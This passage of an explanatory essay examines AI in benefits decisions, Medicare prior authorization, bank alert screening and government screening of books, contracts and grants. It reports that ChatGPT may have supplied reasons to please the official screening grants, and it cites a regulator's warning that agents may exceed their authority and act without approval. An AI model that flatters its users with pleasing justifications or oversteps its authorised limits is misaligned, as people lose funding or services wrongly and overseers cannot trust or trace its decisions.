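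A formal appeal is harder to get. CMS left Medicare's appeal rules unchanged, and those rules apply to denied claims, not to refused requests. So the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. If the doctor won't risk going unpaid, the patient gets neither the treatment nor an appeal.

The companies also earn their money from refusals. For each one that stands, CMS pays

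typical cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The discount reflects the share of claims that Medicare was already denying before the pilot, and the quality multiplier is 90, 95 or 100 percent. If a treatment typically costs Medicare $4,000 and the discount is 10 percent, a company earns nothing for approving it. For denying it, the company earns $900 with the top quality score and $810 with the worst.

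CMS takes back the company's payment for a refusal if the doctor wins an appeal, and doesn't pay if the treatment is approved on a resubmission within 120 days. This safeguard depends on doctors persisting. If a company wrongly refuses 100 of these requests and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed, the company keeps $36,000 for the other 40. Before the pilot began, the American College of Physicians objected in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) to rewarding companies for savings. Medicare's ordinary regional contractors, by contrast, recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

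Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters showing that CMS was soon unhappy with four of the six companies. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It found that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In March, it asked the Washington company about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

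The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS. The group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the wider set of records as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious, and notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. They also don't show how often the clinicians disagreed with the software, which is the figure an outsider would most like to have. The evidence of delay is better. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

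Congress's audit office concluded in May that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The clinician requirement doesn't really fix this, because the clinician works for a company that earns more when it denies a claim. As of early December, the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

### Who is too frail to work

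The meaning of a standard can change quickly, as "medically frail" did in Medicaid's work requirement. In the 2025 law, Congress listed the people the term covers, including those with substance use disorders, disabling mental disorders, and "serious or complex" medical conditions. In June 2026, CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) set out how states should apply the work requirement and added a test that people in the listed groups must also show that their condition "significantly impairs" their ability to meet it. Hays Post's *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the added test on October 29 in a case brought by 25 states and the District of Columbia.

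The ruling settled which of two tests applies, at least for now, but did not define how serious a "serious" condition has to be. A state that wrote the June test into an AI system's instructions in July would have had to remove it in November and reopen any case it had decided under that test. The judge cited the cost to states of altering their verification systems as a harm that money could not repair.

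States are moving carefully with AI as they prepare to enforce Medicaid work requirements. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 43 states, counting the District of Columbia, that must apply them. Six planned to use AI to process documents, match data or support staff, and many others were still considering it. Maryland and New Mexico planned to use AI to analyse medical claims, while Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to use it to interact directly with people on Medicaid, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements*. In all these plans, AI finds or summarises information, and none lets it refuse an exemption.

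Data matching can still affect who loses coverage. State officials in Tolbert and colleagues' focus groups estimated that it could confirm 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees without asking them for anything. That would leave 200,000 to 400,000 of every million people subject to the work requirement to prove their own eligibility. When Arkansas briefly had a work requirement, most people who lost coverage had failed to submit paperwork properly rather than failed to work. A failed match means only that the state is missing information, but if the person doesn't answer the letter that follows, the state refuses coverage. Michigan's fraud findings came about in much the same way.

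Frailty is especially hard to match to existing records. In the survey, 32 states planned to look for it in Medicaid claims, but a new applicant has no claims, and someone who was uninsured may have no doctor to confirm the condition. Twenty-nine states wanted to accept the person's own word when data were missing. Federal rules allow this for the first year, but at least six states will demand documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). An applicant who is too ill to work can be unable to afford a visit to the doctor who could certify it, and better software can't help if no record exists.

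The Medicaid work requirement was due to take effect everywhere on January 1, 2027. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that in November CMS offered states a grace period until June 30 to test their systems without cutting off otherwise eligible people for noncompliance. A state could use those months to run its AI on real cases without acting on the results, and have officials decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answers.

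### Drafting appeals and sorting letters

In 2024, Nevada contracted with Google for a system that reads the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing and drafts a recommended ruling. A human referee reviews the draft and decides. Gizmodo reported that year that state officials expected the write-up to take as little as five minutes in some cases, instead of several hours. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services objected that the system could save that much time only if referees gave the drafts a cursory review.

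She had a point, but unlike most reviewers, a referee who has just conducted a hearing already knows the case. The referee could write down a provisional result when the hearing ends, before opening the draft. This would keep most of the time savings, since typing up the findings takes longer than reaching a conclusion. It would be far riskier to have the drafts approved by a second official who had never heard the claimant.

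The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Officials make the final decision. An internal assessment, released in late 2024 after a freedom of information request, found that the model flagged people at uneven rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department has also used AI to read incoming letters and move those from vulnerable people up the queue. Neither tool decides entitlement, but both affect how long people wait. A flagged applicant who needs an advance to buy food suffers from the delay while officials investigate, even if they clear her.

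### How well models apply eligibility rules

Few studies directly test language models on benefit rules, and those that do mostly involve precise rules. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), Toles and colleagues had models question simulated New York City residents and decide which of several overlapping benefits each household could get. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, had an F1 score of 35.7 out of 100. When the model instead turned the eligibility rules into a computer program that used the missing facts to determine the next question, the score rose to 55.6 with nearly the same number of questions.

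Even the better score is poor. If precision and recall were equal, 44 percent of the benefits the system awarded would be wrong, and it would miss 44 percent of the benefits households were entitled to. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would surely do better. The gain from writing the rules as a program is more likely to last, because it comes from dividing the work sensibly. The program applies income limits consistently throughout a conversation, while the model reads letters and asks questions.

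This fits the advice of Stanford researchers Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, whose article Stanford Health Policy summarises in *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). They would use AI to extract facts from payslips and doctors' notes and to approve clear cases, but they consider it riskier to have AI assess frailty. An agency can't use a model's scores on income and household size to predict how it will apply "serious or complex". To test that, the agency needs cases that the policy owner has decided, including some in which the applicant's file is nearly empty.

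### The missed appointment, worked through

A woman misses a benefits appointment, and her letter says only that her car broke down. The AI enforcer should first ask when the car broke down, whether she had another way to get there, and whether anything stopped her from calling, since the answers could change the result. It should request a garage receipt only if the agency has some reason to doubt her, because a person who can't afford the repair won't have one.

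Suppose she replies that the car broke down that morning and that she didn't call. "Good cause" has at least three possible readings. It could mean that she could not have attended, that someone making a reasonable effort would also have missed the appointment, or that she made a reasonable effort and also called.

| Her situation | Attendance impossible | Reasonable effort | Reasonable effort and a call |
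|---|---|---|---|
| No bus that morning | Excused | Excused | Refused |
| A bus that would have arrived 40 minutes late | Refused | Unclear | Refused |
| Car broke down a month earlier, with a punctual bus | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The enforcer must reject the third reading because the agency's rule requires only "good cause" and the enforcer can't add a duty to call. In the first situation, she has good cause under both of the other readings, so the enforcer can excuse her immediately.

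In the second situation the readings conflict, and even the most generous one is unclear, so the policy owner should decide. The enforcer should keep paying her while it waits for the decision, if the rules allow that.

The third situation points to refusal, but the enforcer still shouldn't refuse her. She may have a reason she didn't think to mention, such as an injury that keeps her from walking to the bus stop. An official should read her letter, give her a chance to respond and sign the decision. That official needs the authority to excuse her and must not earn anything by refusing.

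Under this arrangement, the cases of all 30 claimants in the earlier group would have gone to an official. Some officials would have accepted the enforcer's point about phoning, since reviewers often defer to a machine. But the agency would have had 30 chances to notice the mistake before anyone lost money.

### Should AI be allowed to grant but not deny?

In the worked case, an AI enforcer may approve a claim on its own, but only a person may refuse one. WISeR's rule on clinicians is already a version of this proposal, although the program's payments encourage refusals. The argument for the proposal is that wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals.

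Letting an AI approve claims without staff review has costs. Suppose an agency's AI approves 7,000 of 10,000 claims, and 2 percent of those approvals are mistakes. At $500 each, the 140 wrongful payments cost $70,000, which is probably less than paying staff to examine all 7,000 files. The sum grows if claimants learn which excuses the software accepts, so the agency has to check a random sample of approvals. US states also worry about federal penalties for covering ineligible people, and Mello and Nagireddy expect AI tools to force states to decide which kind of error they would rather risk.

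Wrongful payments can also hurt claimants if the agency later demands the money back, as happened to the Australian and Dutch families. An agency that lets software approve claims should not recover a payment from someone who told the truth, because the agency made the mistake and chose to save on checking.

The other 3,000 claims go to officials. Of these, 1,860 (62 percent) deserve refusal, compared with 20 percent of the original claims. An official who knows this will begin to treat "the AI didn't approve it" as a recommendation to refuse, even though 1,140 of the 3,000 claimants deserve their money. The agency can weaken this effect by mixing in some unmarked claims that the AI would have approved.

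Those 1,140 people also wait longer than the rest. People with irregular jobs, poor English or no doctor will be over-represented among them, because software approves claims most easily when the records are complete and the letter is clear. If the agency cuts its staff because the AI handles most claims, the wait may last for months. Someone already receiving a benefit can keep it in the meantime, but a new applicant gets nothing until an official decides. The right to refuse therefore needs a deadline. If no official has decided within, say, 15 working days, the agency should start provisional payments, at least for benefits that people need for food, rent or medical care.

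For some precise rules, a ban on automated refusals seems to waste officials' time on hopeless claims. If an applicant confirms that she earns $90,000 a year and the limit is $22,024, an official can add very little, and a quick refusal lets her look for help elsewhere. Software could safely issue that refusal if she confirmed the figure herself and can still ask for a person. Robodebt would have failed this test because its figures were averages that the recipients had never confirmed. A refusal based on "good cause" or "medically frail" would also fail, since a claimant can confirm every fact in her file without agreeing that she is well enough to work.

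## Compliance screening

Compliance screening is the search for possible breaches of a rule in a large stream of records. A bank looking for money laundering, for example, has to find cases itself among millions of payments that are nearly all innocent, whereas a benefits agency decides claims that people bring to it. Most of what screening flags is innocent, and would be even if everyone agreed on what the rule meant.

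Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is illicit, and the bank's software flags 90 percent of illicit payments and 2 percent of innocent ones. Out of a million payments, it flags 900 of the 1,000 illicit ones and 19,980 of the 999,000 innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

900 ÷ (900 + 19,980) = 4.3 percent.

Catching every illicit payment would raise the share of flagged payments that are illicit to only 4.8 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would raise it to 31 percent.

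These proportions also make accuracy a poor test of an AI agent that reviews the flags. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would be right 95.7 percent of the time. A useful agent might correctly close 95 percent of the innocent alerts and keep 90 percent of the illicit ones. It would leave the staff 1,809 alerts, 45 percent of them illicit, instead of 20,880. But 90 of its 19,071 closures would be illicit alerts. An auditor who rechecked 300 random closures would have about a one in four chance of missing all 90, so a bank also needs to plant known laundering cases in the agent's queue.

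### How a bank reviews an alert

The review has four steps, which the baker's $38,000 "oven deposit" can illustrate.

1. Alert. Software flags the payment because it is 18 times her largest previous payment abroad.
2. Context. An analyst looks up her business, her past payments and the company receiving the money. The analyst may ask her for an invoice, but must not reveal that the bank has reported her.
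3. Judgment. Someone decides whether the facts meet the legal standard. A US bank must report a payment of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime.
4. Closure or report. The bank closes the alert, or sends a report to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence, usually within 30 days.

"Reason to suspect" is vague about how strong the reason must be. An English court held in 2006 that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it. In the example above, about 1 alert in 23 is illicit, which is a more than fanciful possibility. A bank that relied on that rate alone would report every alert, and the review would be pointless. The reason has to concern the particular payment, beyond the fact that software flagged it.

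US regulations help a little with the question in the baker's handover note. They require a bank to report an unusual payment, or one with no apparent lawful purpose, only if the bank knows of "no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. If the bank never asked the baker for the invoice, it has barely examined those facts.

Software companies now sell AI agents that gather context on an alert and draft a judgment, and some close alerts on their own. Vendors advertise large cuts in false alarms, but those figures mean little unless the vendor also reports how many illicit payments the agent let through. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority and make decisions that are hard to trace.

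In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to report. This spares analysts some pointless paperwork, but a bank that uses an AI agent should still keep notes on these decisions. The notes cost almost nothing to store, and without them nobody can find out why the agent closed the 90 illicit alerts.

### Why banks report too much

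A bank that fails to report money launderers can face large penalties. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 over failures in its monitoring. Banks face no comparable fines for needless reports, and US law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report.

Suppose each missed report costs a bank $10,000 in expected fines, and each report costs $200 to prepare. The bank then saves money by reporting any payment with more than a 2 percent probability of being illicit (200 / 10,000). The average alert has a 4.3 percent probability, which is above that threshold before anyone reads it. If an AI agent cuts the cost of a report to $20, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Cheaper reports therefore make over-reporting worse, even if the agent estimates every probability perfectly.

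The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, excessive fines lead banks to send so many reports that the authorities can't pick out the useful ones. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $500 fee would raise the reporting threshold to 5.2 percent, so the bank would again have to read its alerts before reporting. But a fee might also deter banks from reporting real launderers, which a government would find hard to defend.

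The legal threshold for reporting is arguably meant to be low. A report is a tip rather than a finding of guilt, and investigators may combine several weak tips into a strong case, so a report about an innocent customer can be correct under the rule. This is a fair defence of many reports that lead nowhere, but not of reports made without any reason specific to the payment. Those reports can also harm the customer, because a bank may close the account of someone it has repeatedly reported.

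An agent can inherit the bank's caution in several ways. Its instructions may require it to report when in doubt, or the bank may score it only on missed reports. If engineers train it on analysts' past decisions, it learns which payments worried the analysts rather than which ones were laundering, because banks seldom find out what became of a report. A bank can at least score its agent on needless reports too, but it can't decide what "reason to suspect" means, because the government wrote the rule. The authorities would have to provide examples of decided cases, including payments that banks were right not to report.

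### Loose orders and short prompts

Public bodies have also used language models to screen books, contracts and grants under loosely worded laws or orders. The table compares each rule's wording with what an official asked the model.

| Material | The rule | The question in the prompt | What the model saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| School library books in Iowa | No "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act" | Does the book contain a description or depiction of a sex act? | The title |
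| US Veterans Affairs contracts | Review contracts and end them "where appropriate" to cut or redirect spending | Does the contract directly support patient care, and could staff do the work instead? | The first 10,000 characters |
| US humanities grants | End grants that "provide or advance" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | Does the project "relate at all to DEI"? | A short description |

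### Library books in Iowa

Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City school district, asked ChatGPT about roughly 50 commonly banned books, and that the district removed 19. The district did not screen its whole catalogue, contrary to some accounts. According to The Verge, Exman's list drew on sources such as news articles and Wikipedia, she asked about each book once, and administrators checked the results with a librarian.

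Starting with challenged books probably made more of the flags correct, because those books are more likely to contain sex. It also meant that people who complain about books, in Iowa or elsewhere, effectively chose which ones the district would examine.

ChatGPT had only the title, so its answer depended on whatever its training data contained about the book. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books* reports that journalists at Popular Science repeated the test and got contradictory answers about the 19 books. The Verge also got different answers, though it asked a slightly different question, about "explicit or sexual scenes". Exman could have found this inconsistency in an afternoon by asking ChatGPT about each book twice.

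The law defined "sex act" by citing a section of Iowa's criminal code, but the prompt left the definition out. The word "description" remained vague. Neither the legislature nor the district had decided whether it covers half a sentence in a novel mentioning that two characters slept together.

Exman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the law held teachers personally liable and that the state education department was providing no guidance. Her district was in much the same position as a bank, since it risked punishment for missing a book but not for removing one needlessly.

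She also argued that it was "simply not feasible to read every book", according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). Reading a whole library isn't feasible, but reading the relevant pages of 19 books is. Current models can read full novels and point to passages, which a librarian could then judge against a definition the district had published. A federal judge suspended the book ban in December 2023, an appeals court revived it in August 2024, and more litigation followed.

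### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia did part of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. He was a software engineer with DOGE, the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, and had no background in health care or government. The news organisation ProPublica, which obtained his code, reports that he finished a first version on his second day. The code labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

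The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Because the prompt exempted only "direct patient care", the model flagged internet service as "multiple layers removed" from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had extracted no information for that contract, and flagged it on the grounds that nothing showed a link to patient care. The missing information was held against the contractor, as silence had been held against unemployed people in Michigan.

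The prompt also instructed the model to cancel DEI contracts, without defining DEI, but the model flagged very few on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract rarely contain information about DEI. The prompt's corrections for past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one correction had probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't "aggressive enough". Repeated corrections of that kind will push any screen towards flagging more, regardless of the rule it applies.

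Lavingia says that nobody ended a contract without human review, and the VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. VA employees described a less thorough review. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given them only hours to defend a contract, in no more than 255 characters, and many said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations, since the VA ended nearly 600 contracts in all and has not explained its choices. Members of Congress later questioned the VA about the tool, and the department defended its review as a "commonsense precedent".

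### Humanities grants

More is known about the grants because the people who lost them sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge reconstructs the screening from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had already rated their recent grants for connections to DEI or the other subjects that the president's orders opposed. They marked 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning no risk, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Justin Fox of DOGE then submitted those grants to ChatGPT and asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.

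Any screen of those grants would have raised mostly false alarms, because the staff had already removed the ones they suspected. Fox's final list of 1,057 "DEI" grants combined ChatGPT's flags with the staff's. About 400 grants had neither, which implies that ChatGPT flagged roughly 750 of the 1,162. It flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged two of 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment, according to Fortune (2026).

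McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That may be part of the explanation, but nobody tested it. The words "relate at all" are also broad enough to justify a yes about almost any work of history.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, objected. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he told Fox that projects should keep their funding if the explanation showed no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected this. The government could not identify a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and left the grant in place.

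Fox and Cavanaugh also cancelled most of the 400 or so grants that ChatGPT had not flagged, because they presumed that anything awarded under President Biden was wasteful unless it suited the new administration. They ended more than 1,400 grants and spared only about 40. ChatGPT's mistakes mattered, but many grantees would have lost their grants whatever it had answered.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. The government appealed in July, and the case was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors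 Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Who supplied the definition

In all three cases the rule was vague, and whoever wrote the prompt decided part of what it meant, perhaps without noticing. Lavingia turned an instruction to save money "where appropriate" into a test of direct patient care, which the president's order doesn't mention. Fox replaced "provide or advance" with "relate at all to", so a book attacking diversity programmes would count under his question but not under the order. The model interpreted whatever was still vague, such as "DEI" or "description".

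Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a shift in interpretive authority. In these cases, the people who deployed the models seem to have gained more of it than the companies that designed them. The same undefined term, "DEI", produced very few flags at the VA and hundreds at the endowment. The models differed, but so did the questions and the text each model received.

Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica reporter, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that a prompt should contain no ambiguity. That is good advice for extracting a contract's value, but no prompt can make "where appropriate" exact, and a precise definition from the wrong person doesn't help. Fox had a precise definition of DEI in mind, which was any grant about a particular minority group. If he had typed it into the prompt, ChatGPT might have spared the Roman laws, but it would still have flagged the projects on Jewish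 women in the Holocaust. The screen would have been more consistent but just as unlawful, since McMahon wrote that the result didn't depend on whether the classifications were coherent.

The policy owner should therefore treat approving the prompt like approving a change to the rule, and compare the prompt with the rule word for word. If the owner refuses to explain the rule, as Exman says Iowa's education department did, the body that has to apply it should publish its own written interpretation. Somebody also has to keep the prompt. The government first gave McMahon's court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more only after the court ordered it to.

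The people who lost grants could not have learned any of this from their letters, which cited the president's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Lavingia, to his credit, published his code. Some VA contractors then wrote to him, either to find out why they had lost their contracts or to make sure they would keep them.
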